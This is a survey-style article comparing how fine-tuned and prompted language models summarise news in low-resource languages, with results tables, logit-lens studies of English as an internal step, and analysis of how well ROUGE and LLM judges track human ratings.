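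Low-rank adaptation also produced summaries that stayed closer to the article. Whitehouse and colleagues used another model to estimate how well the article supported each summary sentence. With all the training pairs, the smaller model's summaries scored 42.9 after full fine-tuning and 51.2 after low-rank adaptation, compared with 48.5 for the BBC's own summaries. Full fine-tuning had the higher ROUGE-L despite its lower support score. It may have taught the model to add outside facts, as the BBC's journalists do, without their knowledge of what was true.

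In another test, Whitehouse and colleagues trained on ten languages and tested on ten others. They either trained one low-rank correction on all ten training languages or trained one for each language and averaged them. The two methods had almost the same average score, but averaging worked better for Kirundi, Scottish Gaelic, Somali and Yoruba. The researchers suspect that languages with many training pairs dominate joint training, to the detriment of those with few. With 64 labelled examples per test language, few enough for a developer to write by hand, training the joint correction further raised average ROUGE-L from 22.6 to 25.9.

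### English PEGASUS against mT5

If covering many languages costs a model some quality in each, an English-only model should beat a multilingual one in English. Rafi and colleagues fine-tuned PEGASUS on a fifth of XL-Sum's English training pairs and compared it with the jointly fine-tuned mT5:

| Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS | 39.12 | 17.47 | 30.89 |
| mT5 | 37.60 | 15.15 | 29.88 |

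PEGASUS was ahead on all three measures, most clearly on ROUGE-2. But the models differ in much more than the number of languages in their pre-training:

- Zhang and colleagues designed PEGASUS's pre-training task for summarisation. mT5's task is more general.
- One version of PEGASUS learned from news, which suits a test on BBC articles, and mT5 from general web pages.
- Rafi and colleagues fine-tuned PEGASUS on English alone, while Hasan and colleagues had fine-tuned mT5 on every language in XL-Sum.
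- PEGASUS comes in sizes of 223 and 568 million parameters, and Rafi and colleagues don't state which they used.
- They took mT5's scores from its developers instead of running both models through the same test.

Any of the first three could explain a lead of 2.3 points, so the result is only weak evidence that covering 101 languages lowers mT5's English quality somewhat. Rafi and colleagues tested only English, so their result can't show how English pre-training affects summaries in other languages.

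### Single-language models in French, Arabic and Bengali

Models pre-trained on one language other than English give a better test. If learning from a single language were the fault, these models should write poor summaries in their own language. Three teams compared such models with multilingual ones on the same articles, with these ROUGE-2 results:

| Test | Single-language model | Score | Multilingual model | Score |
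|---|---|---|---|---|
| French news abstracts | BARThez, 165 million parameters | 12.8 | mBART, 610 million | 13.1 |
| French news titles | BARThez, 165 million | 23.7 | mBART, 610 million | 23.7 |
| XL-Sum, Arabic | AraBART, 139 million | 14.6 | mT5, 582 million | 12.7 |
| XL-Sum, Bengali | BanglaT5, 247 million | 13.7 | mBART-50, 611 million | 10.4 |

The single-language models roughly matched the multilingual ones in French and beat them in Arabic and Bengali, with less than half the parameters.

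In *BARThez*, Kamal Eddine, Tixier and Vazirgiannis (2020) also trained a copy of their network without pre-training. It scored 8.2 on the abstracts, so French pre-training added 4.5 points. BARThez and mBART were pre-trained on similar amounts of French (66 and 56 gigabytes), which may be why their scores were so close. Eleven native speakers also compared summaries of 14 articles in pairs. A model's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. BARThez scored 21 and mBART 12, so readers preferred the French model although its ROUGE score was slightly lower.

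The best French model was based on the multilingual mBART. Kamal Eddine, Tixier and Vazirgiannis continued mBART's pre-training on the French corpus they had used for BARThez, which raised its score on the abstracts to 13.7 and its human rating to 27. Knowledge from other languages apparently helped even though French has plenty of text.

Kamal Eddine, Tomeh and colleagues (2022), in *AraBART*, tested their Arabic model on XL-Sum and on headlines from seven news sources. Its lead over mBART tended to be larger where the reference summaries copied less from the articles. On the source whose summaries copied the most, mBART was slightly ahead. This makes sense, because a model that copies a phrase doesn't have to compose the Arabic itself.

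Their study also shows the risk of taking scores from other papers. They ran the publicly released mT5 summariser themselves and got a ROUGE-2 of 12.7 in Arabic. Its developers' updated score, reproduced in *mLongT5*, is 14.79, slightly higher than AraBART's 14.6. Differences in the test articles, the clean-up of the Arabic text or the generation settings could each explain the discrepancy. Rafi and colleagues' comparison of PEGASUS with published mT5 scores has the same weakness, though the published English scores nearly match (15.15 and 15.18).

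Bengali is the most informative of the three cases because it is a low-resource language. Bhattacharjee, Hasan and colleagues (2022), in *BanglaNLG and BanglaT5*, pre-trained a T5 on 27.5 gigabytes of Bengali from carefully chosen websites, then fine-tuned it and several multilingual models on the same 8,102 Bengali pairs from XL-Sum. BanglaT5 scored 3.3 ROUGE-2 points higher than mBART-50 and 3.4 higher than mT5. It also scored higher than the 12.11 that mT5's developers later reported for joint fine-tuning on every language.

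Going by Bhattacharjee and colleagues' figures, BanglaT5 succeeded with a corpus of only about 1.9 billion tokens, roughly a quarter of the Bengali in mC4. But they trained it for 3 million steps of 65,536 tokens, or 197 billion tokens in total, which is about a hundred passes through the corpus. mT5 trained on roughly 57 billion tokens of English, its largest language, so BanglaT5 got far more training in Bengali than mT5 got in any language. BanglaT5's total also exceeds the 144 billion tokens at which Longpre and colleagues' single-language models began to overtake an adapted multilingual one. Its vocabulary of 32,000 tokens was also built for Bengali alone.

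Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute the result to the quality of their pre-training text. Their experiment can't separate that from the effects of extra training or the vocabulary, so it doesn't prove that pre-training on one language is better than pre-training on many. It does show that pre-training on a single language, even with a modest amount of text, is no handicap when the summaries are in that language. An English-only summariser's weakness in Bengali must therefore come from being pre-trained on English, rather than from being pre-trained on only one language.

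### Regional models and missing languages

For languages with far less text than Bengali, such as Yoruba, one compromise is to pre-train on a group of related or neighbouring languages. *IndicBART* (2021) describes a model for 11 Indian languages that converts their different scripts to Devanagari, the script of Hindi, so that related words can share tokens. It has 244 million parameters, 40% as many as mBART-50. Their ROUGE-L scores on XL-Sum were close in most languages:

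| Language | mBART-50 | IndicBART | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 31.71 | 30.94 | −0.77 |
| Bengali | 21.87 | 21.46 | −0.41 |
| Gujarati | 18.28 | 18.20 | −0.08 |
| Marathi | 18.33 | 19.00 | +0.67 |
| Tamil | 19.50 | 20.40 | +0.90 |
| Telugu | 13.34 | 14.38 | +1.04 |
| Punjabi | 22.14 | 24.82 | +2.68 |

IndicBART's largest lead was in Punjabi, the only one of these languages missing from mBART-50's pre-training. This would be expected if pre-training on the wrong languages harms summaries, but one language is weak evidence. Converting the text to a single script also helped in six of the seven languages, compared with a version of IndicBART that kept the scripts separate. *IndicNLG Benchmark* (2022) found IndicBART competitive or better on other writing tasks, including headlines.

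*Better Quality Pre-training Data and T5 Models for African Languages* (Oladipo, Adeyemi and colleagues, 2023) introduced AfriTeVa V2, a model pre-trained for African languages. According to its model card, *AfriTeVa V2 Base*, it improved on existing models in summarisation. *AfriHG* (2024) reports that it was pre-trained on 29.3 gigabytes of cleaned mC4 text in 20 languages. AfriTeVa V2 therefore differs from mT5 in both its regional focus and the quality of its training text, and either could explain the improvement.

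A model can score well in a language missing from its pre-training. mBART-50 was not pre-trained on Manipuri, yet its ROUGE-2 on PMIndiaSum was 41.3 in Manipuri and 30.5 in Bengali. Urlana and colleagues suggest that it helped that the Manipuri articles were written in Bengali script. But copying the first sentence of each article would have scored 38.3, so the model may have needed very little Manipuri.

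*GreekBART* (2023) compares a Greek BART with two larger mBART models that had no Greek in their pre-training. The Greek model was better overall at writing abstracts, but both mBART models were better at writing titles. The paper attributes the mBART models' success to the size of the fine-tuning set, which has more than 100,000 Greek examples. Fine-tuning on enough labelled pairs can apparently make up for much of the missing pre-training in a language, but XL-Sum has only 6,316 pairs in Yoruba and 4,559 in Igbo.

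## Tests of prompted large language models on low-resource languages

Many languages have too few documents paired with summaries for fine-tuning, so their speakers depend on prompted large language models and on what those models learned of the language in training.

In *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages*, Palen-Michel and Lignos tested six prompted large language models on news in 18 languages, including Amharic, Haitian Creole, Khmer and Yoruba. They chose languages that have few article-summary pairs in XL-Sum and LR-Sum and that come from a range of language families.

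The first tests covered three smaller models: Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Aya-101 (12.9 billion). The prompt for Mixtral and Llama 3 named the output language three times and told the model not to add a translation or an explanation. Later tests covered Gemma 3 (27 billion), Aya Expanse (32 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion) on 13 of the languages. The prompt in these later tests asked for a two-sentence summary but didn't name a language, so the models had to infer it from the article.

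Palen-Michel and Lignos scored the output with ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and an LLM judge called M-Prometheus. For ROUGE, they split the text into tokens with mT5's tokenizer instead of into words, because a standard ROUGE program can give text in a non-Latin script a score near zero. For comparison, they fine-tuned a 580-million-parameter mT5 on all the languages in both datasets.

### Summaries in English

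The smaller models often answered in English, despite the prompt. The table shows the average English share of their output, as measured by a language detector:

| Language | Script | Mixtral | Llama 3 | Aya-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khmer | Khmer | 76.2% | 37.9% | 0.1% |
| Georgian | Georgian | 75.4% | 45.0% | 0.0% |
| Lao | Lao | 63.9% | 49.2% | 0.2% |
| Armenian | Armenian | 60.7% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
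| Burmese | Burmese | 58.6% | 54.0% | 0.1% |
| Sorani Kurdish | Arabic | 55.8% | 16.8% | 0.0% |
| Yoruba | Latin | 17.3% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Macedonian | Cyrillic | 6.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Haitian Creole | Latin | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

The English share was highest in languages with their own scripts. Macedonian summaries were almost entirely in Macedonian even though the language uses Cyrillic, so a non-Latin script alone isn't enough to cause the problem. Macedonian is closely related to Bulgarian and more distantly to Russian, so the models had probably been trained on far more text that resembles it.

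Palen-Michel and Lignos read some of the English answers. A few were plausible summaries of the article, such as one about an American ambassador's visit to Luang Prabang in Laos. Others were apologies. Mixtral's response to one Lao article cited "unusual characters" as a problem and requested a translation, and a Llama 3 response requested the article, which was already in the prompt. Some answers began in the right language and then switched to English.

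Output in the wrong language explains part of these models' low scores. In Khmer, Llama 3 had a ROUGE-L of 8.8, compared with 13.8 for Aya-101, but 37.9% of Llama 3's output was in English. If that portion scored zero, the rest would have averaged about 14, roughly the same as Aya-101.

The larger models rarely answered entirely in English, but they sometimes added English comments to a summary in the right language. Gemma 3 did this most often, for example by adding an unrequested translation. In Pashto, Sorani Kurdish and Amharic, the models were more likely to add a transliteration or pronunciation guide. Palen-Michel and Lignos removed the extra text before scoring, so the scores don't reflect the nuisance to readers.

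### Prompted models against fine-tuned mT5

The fine-tuned mT5 had a higher ROUGE-L than every prompted model in all 22 tests, 13 on LR-Sum and nine on XL-Sum. Its lead over the best of them ranged from 0.9 points in Igbo to 20 in Khmer. These are some of the LR-Sum results:

| Language | Aya-101 | Aya Expanse | Gemma 3 | Llama 3.3 | Fine-tuned mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khmer | 13.8 | 13.0 | 13.1 | 15.0 | 35.1 |
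| Burmese | 13.8 | 23.9 | 11.6 | 18.1 | 37.9 |
| Lao | 20.9 | 21.4 | 12.5 | 23.5 | 37.0 |
| Georgian | 19.9 | 17.8 | 17.1 | 20.1 | 25.5 |
| Somali | 21.0 | 23.8 | 19.6 | 23.4 | 28.6 |
| Amharic | 14.6 | 20.5 | 16.9 | 21.8 | 24.4 |
| Haitian Creole | 16.9 | 20.5 | 17.0 | 20.1 | 23.2 |

The mT5 scores come from a new training run. In their earlier paper on LR-Sum, Palen-Michel and Lignos reported 31.3 for Khmer, which is still more than twice Aya-101's score.

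English-centric pre-training can't explain the gap between Aya-101 and the fine-tuned model that beat it, because Aya-101 is itself a version of mT5. *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023) describes it as an mT5 trained to follow instructions in many languages. It is also over twenty times the size of the fine-tuned model. Most of the gap must therefore come from what happened after pre-training.

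House style is one likely cause of the gap between the fine-tuned mT5 and the prompted models. mT5 was fine-tuned on thousands of summaries from the same news outlets that supplied the test, so it had learned their usual length and phrasing. A prompted model could write an equally useful summary and score lower because it included a different detail or used a different word.

House style may not be the whole explanation. Palen-Michel and Lignos also fine-tuned separate mT5 models on one language each. With 3,888 Khmer training pairs, mT5 reached 27.5, far above the prompted models. With 511 pairs in Georgian and 452 in Haitian Creole, it reached only 18.1 and 18.7, below the best prompted model in each. Those two models had also learned from the outlet's own summaries, although a few hundred examples may be too few to learn a style.

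Several of the prompted models, including all three smaller ones, also ran in compressed form, with their parameters stored at lower precision to save memory. Compression can lower quality by different amounts in different languages, and the loss shows up more in human ratings than in automatic metrics. Compression probably doesn't account for a 20-point gap in Khmer, but it could matter where the scores are close.

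M-Prometheus, a judge model that grades summaries from 1 to 5 without a reference, favoured the prompted models and tended to give Aya Expanse higher grades than the fine-tuned mT5. To check the grades, Palen-Michel and Lignos compared them with ROUGE and BERTScore on Llama 3.3's summaries. The agreement was better in English, while in low-resource languages the grades varied more and generally didn't rise with the other scores.

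Palen-Michel and Lignos conclude that the judge may be less reliable in low-resource languages. It is built on Qwen 2.5, and its developers tested it on about 30 languages, most of them high-resource. It may also give higher scores to models whose training resembles its own. But poor agreement with ROUGE doesn't prove that the judge was wrong, since its scores could reflect qualities that ROUGE doesn't measure. Ratings by speakers of these languages would help settle the question, but Palen-Michel and Lignos had no funding for them.

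### Synthetic examples and the Sorani Kurdish exception

Where labelled pairs are scarce, a developer can generate more. Palen-Michel and Lignos made up to 6,000 synthetic pairs per language from Wikipedia in three ways:

- **Extraction.** A program picks two important sentences from an article to serve as its summary.
- **Self-training.** An mT5 that has already learned to summarise writes a summary of the article.
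- **Back-summarisation.** A model takes two extracted sentences and writes an article to go with them.

They added these pairs to the real ones for a single language and fine-tuned mT5 again. At least one method raised ROUGE-L in each of the seven languages they tried, but no method was consistently best. In Armenian, back-summarisation lowered the score from 20.2 to 15.6. About 97% of the two-word sequences in the resulting summaries didn't occur in the articles, so the model was probably writing irrelevant text.

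Multilingual fine-tuning still worked better in every language except Sorani Kurdish, where a single-language mT5 with synthetic data scored 44.4. The multilingual model scored 34.7 in the earlier LR-Sum paper and 39.2 in the new run. The Sorani model trained on extracted sentences mostly copied from the article. Only 4.6% of the words in its summaries were missing from the article, compared with 38.9% in the human-written ones, so its high score is weak evidence that it had learned to write Sorani well.

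Sorani was also the only language in which the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat all three larger models, scoring 29.8 against 21.9 for the best of them. Copying may again be the reason, since Llama 3's ROUGE-2 was unusually high for its ROUGE-1 (24.9 against 39.4), as one would expect if it had reproduced long stretches of the article.

### Translating into English and back

If a model is best at summarising English, it could translate the article into English, summarise it there and translate the summary back. Palen-Michel and Lignos tested this with Gemma 3 and Aya Expanse, using the same model for all three steps. In every language, it scored lower than the best plain prompt. That comparison favours plain prompting, since it takes the best of several models, but each model usually did worse than its own direct summaries as well:

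| Language | Gemma 3, direct | Gemma 3, via English | Aya Expanse, direct | Aya Expanse, via English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khmer | 13.1 | 10.8 | 13.0 | 3.5 |
| Burmese | 11.6 | 8.8 | 23.9 | 8.1 |
| Lao | 12.5 | 13.3 | 21.4 | 6.4 |
| Amharic | 16.9 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 10.8 |
| Somali | 19.6 | 15.6 | 23.8 | 13.4 |

Gemma 3 gained slightly in Lao. Its BERTScore rose in both Lao and Burmese, where its direct summaries had been particularly weak.

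Translating the article into English and the summary back exposes the summary to two rounds of translation errors, and a model that writes poor Khmer is unlikely to translate into Khmer well. It also removes much of the article's original wording, which lowers ROUGE even if the meaning is preserved. Vu and colleagues had found that translation helped their fully fine-tuned mT5, but that model was losing points by answering in English. The larger prompted models did this less, so translation had less to fix.

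### English articles summarised in 24 languages

*Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (Ryu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related task, summarizing English articles in another language. It used the same 200 news articles for every language, so differences in the source text can't affect the comparison between languages.

Google's translation service translated the expert-written English summaries into 24 languages to serve as references. GPT-4o-mini then checked the translations and found major errors in at most five of the 200 in any language. Ryu and colleagues scored the generated summaries mainly with G-Eval, in which an LLM grades coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance on a five-point scale.

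The table shows the average of the four grades when each model wrote the summary directly. For English, the models summarised an English article in English.

| Output language | Qwen3.5, 2 billion | Tiny Aya, 3.35 billion | gpt-oss, 20 billion | Qwen3.5, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.52 | 4.56 | 4.64 | 4.75 |
| Chinese | 4.40 | 4.32 | 4.58 | 4.75 |
| Spanish | 4.39 | 4.54 | 4.63 | 4.71 |
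| Hindi | 3.01 | 4.32 | 4.29 | 4.35 |
| Bengali | 2.39 | 4.03 | 4.30 | 4.37 |
| Khmer | 1.18 | 4.45 | 3.90 | 4.23 |
| Burmese | 1.32 | 3.64 | 2.31 | 4.09 |
| Georgian | 1.23 | 1.62 | 3.48 | 4.11 |

The gap between English and Bengali was over two points in the smallest model but 0.38 in the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. Burmese summaries improved from nearly useless to fairly good. Size isn't the only factor, since gpt-oss has more than twice as many parameters as the larger Qwen3.5 and did much worse in Burmese. Tiny Aya, whose developers trained it more evenly across languages, did better than both in Khmer but failed in Georgian. The choice of training languages probably matters as much as size.

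An LLM judge assigned these grades, and Palen-Michel and Lignos's results cast doubt on such judges in low-resource languages, but other metrics can be worse. In Khmer, the smallest model's summaries had a BERTScore of 0.860, higher than the larger Qwen3.5's 0.822 and well above the smallest model's 0.750 in English. The language model used to compute that BERTScore probably can't represent Khmer text properly, so almost any Khmer summary is scored as similar to the reference.

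Errors also differed between languages. One article mentioned a Scottish Cup football semi-final. One model's German summary got this right, but its Hungarian summary called the match the final, and its Turkish summary placed it in a "Champions Cup".

Ryu and colleagues also compared direct summaries with two-step methods. Either the model summarised the article in English and translated the summary, or it translated the whole article first and then summarised the translation:

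| Model and output language | Direct | Summarise, then translate | Translate, then summarise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (2 billion), Bengali | 2.39 | 3.03 | 3.19 |
| Qwen3.5 (9 billion), Bengali | 4.37 | 4.29 | 4.24 |
| gpt-oss, Burmese | 2.31 | 2.75 | 3.03 |
| Tiny Aya, Khmer | 4.45 | 4.22 | 1.74 |

Splitting the task helped where the direct summary was poor, but made little difference or did harm where it was already good. Translating first was risky because errors in the long translation carried over into the summary. In these tests the article was already in English, so with summarising first, only the short summary had to be translated. Palen-Michel and Lignos's models had to translate a whole article into English before summarising it, which may be why their results were worse.

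### African languages and the strongest models

*AfroBench* covers 64 African languages and 15 tasks, including summarisation. Ojo and colleagues first posted the paper in November 2023 and updated it in June 2025. For summarisation, they used XL-Sum articles in ten African languages. They tried three prompts per model and reported the best result, which slightly overstates the performance an ordinary user can expect, since the user doesn't know in advance which wording will work.

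The benchmark's headline results are averages over many tasks, including classification, translation and mathematics, so they are only indirect evidence about summaries. Its two closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, averaged at least 13 points more than the best open model, Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored over 25 points higher in English than in 14 African languages, and Gemma 2 over 40 points higher. The comparison with English appears to use a shorter version of the benchmark, whose seven tasks don't include summarisation. Prompted models also did worse on average than fine-tuned ones, which fits the mT5 results.

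*FormosanBench* (2025), a benchmark for Austronesian languages of Taiwan, includes summarisation for languages with even less text. Its prompt describes the model as an expert in the language and requires output in that language only.

None of these results shows how well the strongest models of late 2026 summarise in low-resource languages. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and Palen-Michel and Lignos, like Ryu and colleagues, tested open models with at most 70 billion parameters. The larger Qwen3.5 did better than the smaller one, so the best current models probably have a smaller gap in Bengali or Burmese than the models in these tests. Only tests of the current models can show how much of the gap remains, especially in a language such as Yoruba.

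### English as an internal step

A model that reads Khmer and writes Khmer might still process the content in something closer to English. Researchers look for this with a method called the logit lens. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which adjusts a vector for every token. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a large table of numbers to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies this final step early:

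P(w | h) = softmax(W × h)

Here h is the vector after some middle layer, W is the table, w is a token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The result shows which word the model would write if it stopped at that layer.

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tracked the probability of possible next words across the layers of Llama 2. They designed prompts with only one sensible next word, such as a list of four French words with Chinese translations, followed by "fleur" (flower) without one. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word for flower nor the English one had a noticeable probability. Around the middle, "flower" became likely. The Chinese word overtook it only near the end, rising sharply over the last five layers. The pattern was similar when the model had to fill a gap in a sentence, and when the output was in German,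 French or Russian.

After studying the model's internal vectors, Wendler and colleagues proposed that the middle layers represent concepts, not words of any language, and that these concepts lie closer to English words because most of the training text was English. On this view, "thinking in English" is a loose description, because the model doesn't produce an English answer internally and then translate it.

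In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) extended the test to whole sentences. For each word that a model wrote, they checked whether the English equivalent had appeared in an earlier layer. In Chinese, it had appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya 23. The English equivalent appeared more often for nouns and verbs than for words such as "the" or "of". Aya 23 was trained on the most languages of the four and used English least, which suggests that this reliance on English comes from the training mix, although the models also differ in size.

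An English word can appear in a middle layer without affecting the output, so Schut and colleagues changed the model's internal vectors directly. They added a vector for a topic, such as animals, to push the model towards writing about it. Topic vectors computed from English sentences generally worked better than ones computed from sentences in the output language, which shows that English-like representations influence the output.

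### Knowing the answer but not the word

An English-like internal step could be harmless if the model converted the result well into the target language. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether this conversion is where models fail in low-resource languages. They had Aya 23 and Llama 3.1, each with 8 billion parameters, translate single words from Spanish, Hindi or Telugu into 36 languages. They then checked whether the middle layers contained the right concept in any language except the source.

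For each pair of languages, they calculated how much of the failure came from the last step:

translation loss = words with the right concept inside but the wrong final answer / all words with the wrong final answer

The loss is the share of a model's wrong words for which it had identified the right concept. If a model gets 60 words out of 100 wrong but had identified the right concept for 45 of them, the loss is 75%. The loss was above 50% for 65% of the language pairs in Aya 23 and 78% in Llama 3.1. From Spanish into Marathi, it was 91% in Llama 3.1, so for most of the words it got wrong, the model had identified the meaning of the Spanish word but failed to produce the Marathi one.

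Low-resource source languages caused a different problem, because Aya 23 often failed to understand a word before translating it. It found the right concept for Telugu words only about a quarter of the time. A summariser that reads and writes Telugu could therefore fail both at understanding the source text and at writing the summary.

In the middle layers, English accounted for 48.5% of the correct answers in Llama 3.1 and 30.7% in Aya 23, and most of the rest were in other high-resource languages. Bafna and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on four language pairs. It reached the right concept about as often as the smaller version but converted it into the target language more successfully.

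These results fit the explanation that models perform poorly in low-resource languages mainly because they have seen too little text in them. They also match Vu and colleagues' finding that mT5's mixed-language summaries often made the right points, but partly in the wrong language. But Bafna and colleagues tested only single words. They caution that for more complex tasks, such as summarisation, it may be harder to tell from the middle layers whether the model has found the right content.

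The method is also in dispute. *LinguaMap* (2026) treats the studies collectively as evidence of an internal "English-thinking" phenomenon. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) questions whether different tools for detecting a model's internal language agree when applied to the same vectors. If they don't, some of the English detected could come from the tool instead of the model. The steering results are less open to this objection because they are based on what the model writes.

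### Where a model switches language while summarising

Ryu and colleagues used the logit lens on summaries in 12 languages with non-Latin scripts. If a model summarised in English first and translated afterwards, the content of the summary should appear in English in earlier layers than the target language does. They computed two scores for every layer and averaged each over all the tokens in the summary:

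- **Translation score.** This is 1 if the most probable token is in the target language's script. Otherwise, it is a language detector's confidence that the token belongs to the target language.
- **Summarisation score.** This is the highest probability that the layer gives to any token from the reference summary. Ryu and colleagues calculated it once with the English reference and once with the translated one.

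In each model, both scores for the target language rose sharply at the same layer (23 in the smaller Qwen3.5, 29 in the larger one and 35 in Tiny Aya). The score for the English reference stayed low throughout. Ryu and colleagues conclude that the models summarise and translate together in the late layers, without a separate English summary.

Chinese was an exception in Qwen3.5, whose training data included a great deal of it. Chinese appeared much earlier than the other languages and replaced English as the main internal language in the middle layers.

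The evidence that the two steps happen together is weaker than it looks. The summarisation score for Bengali, for instance, counts tokens from a Bengali reference, so it can hardly rise before the model starts to favour Bengali tokens. The score also counts any token in the reference, including common ones unrelated to the main points. It covers only the tokens the model generates, although a model could identify the main points while processing the article. The low English score is evidence that the model doesn't produce an English summary first, but it doesn't rule out an earlier choice of content in a form that the logit lens can't decode.

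Numbers, dates and similar details that the model had invented also became probable in these late layers. Ryu and colleagues therefore tried to correct the smaller Qwen3.5 just before layer 23. They had it summarise the same article in English, averaged its internal vectors and removed the part that distinguishes English from the target language. This gave an anchor vector, A. While the model wrote the summary in the target language, they moved each internal vector h a tenth of the way towards the anchor:

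new h = h + 0.1 × (A − h)

In Korean, the fluency grade rose from 3.12 to 3.96, and the other three grades also improved. In Bengali, fluency rose from 1.85 to 2.48 but relevance fell slightly, and in Georgian all four grades fell. The method draws on the model's ability in English, but it still depends on the model being proficient enough in the target language to express the same content. For Bengali, summarising in English and translating the result earned higher grades on all four criteria.

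## Human ratings: whether the scores measure the gap correctly

An LLM judge assigned those grades, and most of the earlier comparisons use ROUGE. These methods could exaggerate the gap by underrating good summaries in Turkish or Bengali, or understate it by overrating bad ones. Checking for either error requires ratings from people who read those languages.

### Word endings and missing spaces

Turkish often uses an ending where English uses a separate word. Suppose a reference and a summary report the same event:

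| | Turkish | English |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Belediye eski köprüyü kapattı | The council closed the old bridge |
| Summary | Eski köprü belediyece kapatıldı | The old bridge was closed by the council |

In English, all six words of the reference appear in the eight-word summary, so ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.86. The Turkish summary has no errors, but it shares only "eski" (old) with its reference, so F1 is 0.25. In the summary, the word for "bridge" loses its object ending, the word for "council" gains an ending that means "by", and the verb becomes passive.

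Researchers have three main remedies:

- **Subword units.** The program compares parts of words. If it separates every stem from its endings, the reference has six parts, the summary has seven, and they share four, so F1 rises to 0.62. Real tokenisers often cut in other places.
- **Lemmatising.** The program first replaces each word with its dictionary form. If it strips every ending here, F1 is 1.
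- **Character-level scores.** A metric called chrF counts shared sequences of characters. "Köprü" and "köprüyü" don't match as words, but they share "köp", "öpr" and "prü".

Lemmatising can remove too much. "Köpek adamı ısırdı" means "the dog bit the man", and "köpeği adam ısırdı" means "the man bit the dog". Without their endings, both contain the same three words, so ROUGE-1 would be perfect for a summary that reversed the facts. (English ROUGE-1 has this flaw already.)

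Chinese has a different problem. It is written without spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces treats a whole sentence as one word. The summary 旧桥被市政府关闭 ("the old bridge was closed by the city government") then scores zero against the reference 市政府关闭了旧桥 ("the city government closed the old bridge"). If the program compares characters instead, the two sentences share seven of their eight characters, and F1 is 0.88. *Beyond N-Grams* (Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty, 2025) points out that some ROUGE programs also delete every character outside the Latin alphabet.

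These faults are another reason not to compare scores across languages. But a metric that gives low scores to all Turkish summaries could still rank them correctly. Researchers test this by correlating the metric's scores with human ratings within a language. A correlation of 1 means that scores and ratings rise together, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

### Matching the reference or serving the reader

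The most favourable evidence for ROUGE comes from Koto, Lau and Baldwin (2021), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Summarization Evaluation across Languages*. They collected 12,960 ratings in English, Indonesian, French, Turkish, Chinese, Russian, German and Spanish. For each language they took 135 documents, each summarized by two models. Three crowd workers compared each summary with the reference and used a slider to rate how much of one text's information also appeared in the other.

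In English, ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.62 with coverage, the share of the reference's content found in the summary. The correlation was slightly lower in Russian, at 0.58, and higher in the other six languages, up to 0.89 in German. BERTScore's correlations with coverage were a little higher on average. English raters agreed with each other least, which may have lowered the English correlations.

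Mondshine and colleagues got far weaker results. They had GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro summarise 400 articles in each of eight languages: Chinese, Yoruba, Japanese, Turkish, Spanish, Ukrainian, Arabic and Hebrew. They damaged a third of the summaries on purpose, for example by swapping names, because ratings in an earlier trial had been too similar to compare. Thirty-six raters read the articles and gave about 20,000 ratings for coherence and completeness. Three languages appear in both studies:

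| Language | ROUGE-1 and coverage of the reference, Koto and colleagues | ROUGE-1 and completeness, Mondshine and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Chinese | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Spanish | 0.67 | 0.13 |

The studies used different articles and models, but the biggest difference is probably what they asked raters to judge. Koto and colleagues' raters never saw the article and judged how closely a summary matched the reference, which is what ROUGE estimates. The later raters judged how well a summary covered the article, which a good summary can do without resembling the reference. ROUGE therefore seems to measure similarity to the reference fairly well in many languages, but usefulness to a reader poorly in all of them.

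*Beyond N-Grams* also concludes that ROUGE fails worst in highly fusional languages such as Arabic and Hebrew. For these two languages together, ROUGE-1's correlation with coherence was −0.25, which suggests that more coherent summaries tended to get lower scores. Separately, the correlations were 0.10 for Arabic and −0.31 for Hebrew, so the negative correlation comes from Hebrew alone.

The Hebrew articles came from a different dataset, and the Hebrew raters may have used a different scale. Their reported coherence ratings average 3.8 with a standard deviation of 1.1, but on the study's four-point scale, the standard deviation can't exceed about 0.75 at that average. If the scales differ, pooling the Hebrew and Arabic ratings would distort the results. For chrF, the pooled correlation is −0.46, but it is 0.09 in Arabic alone and −0.21 in Hebrew alone.

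The remedies had mixed effects on these correlations. When Mondshine and colleagues computed ROUGE-L over multilingual BERT's subwords, its correlation with coherence rose from −0.26 to 0.46 in Hebrew but fell from 0.34 to 0.28 in Turkish. Smaller units raise the scores of both good and bad Turkish summaries, so they can make the scores fairer without improving the ranking.

For low-resource languages, the paper favours COMET, a metric trained on human ratings of machine translations. In its low-resource group (Turkish, Ukrainian, Hebrew and Yoruba), COMET's correlations were 0.18 with coherence and 0.24 with completeness. In Yoruba alone they were 0.01 and 0.06, which makes COMET almost useless there. ROUGE-1's correlations were 0.12 and 0.11.

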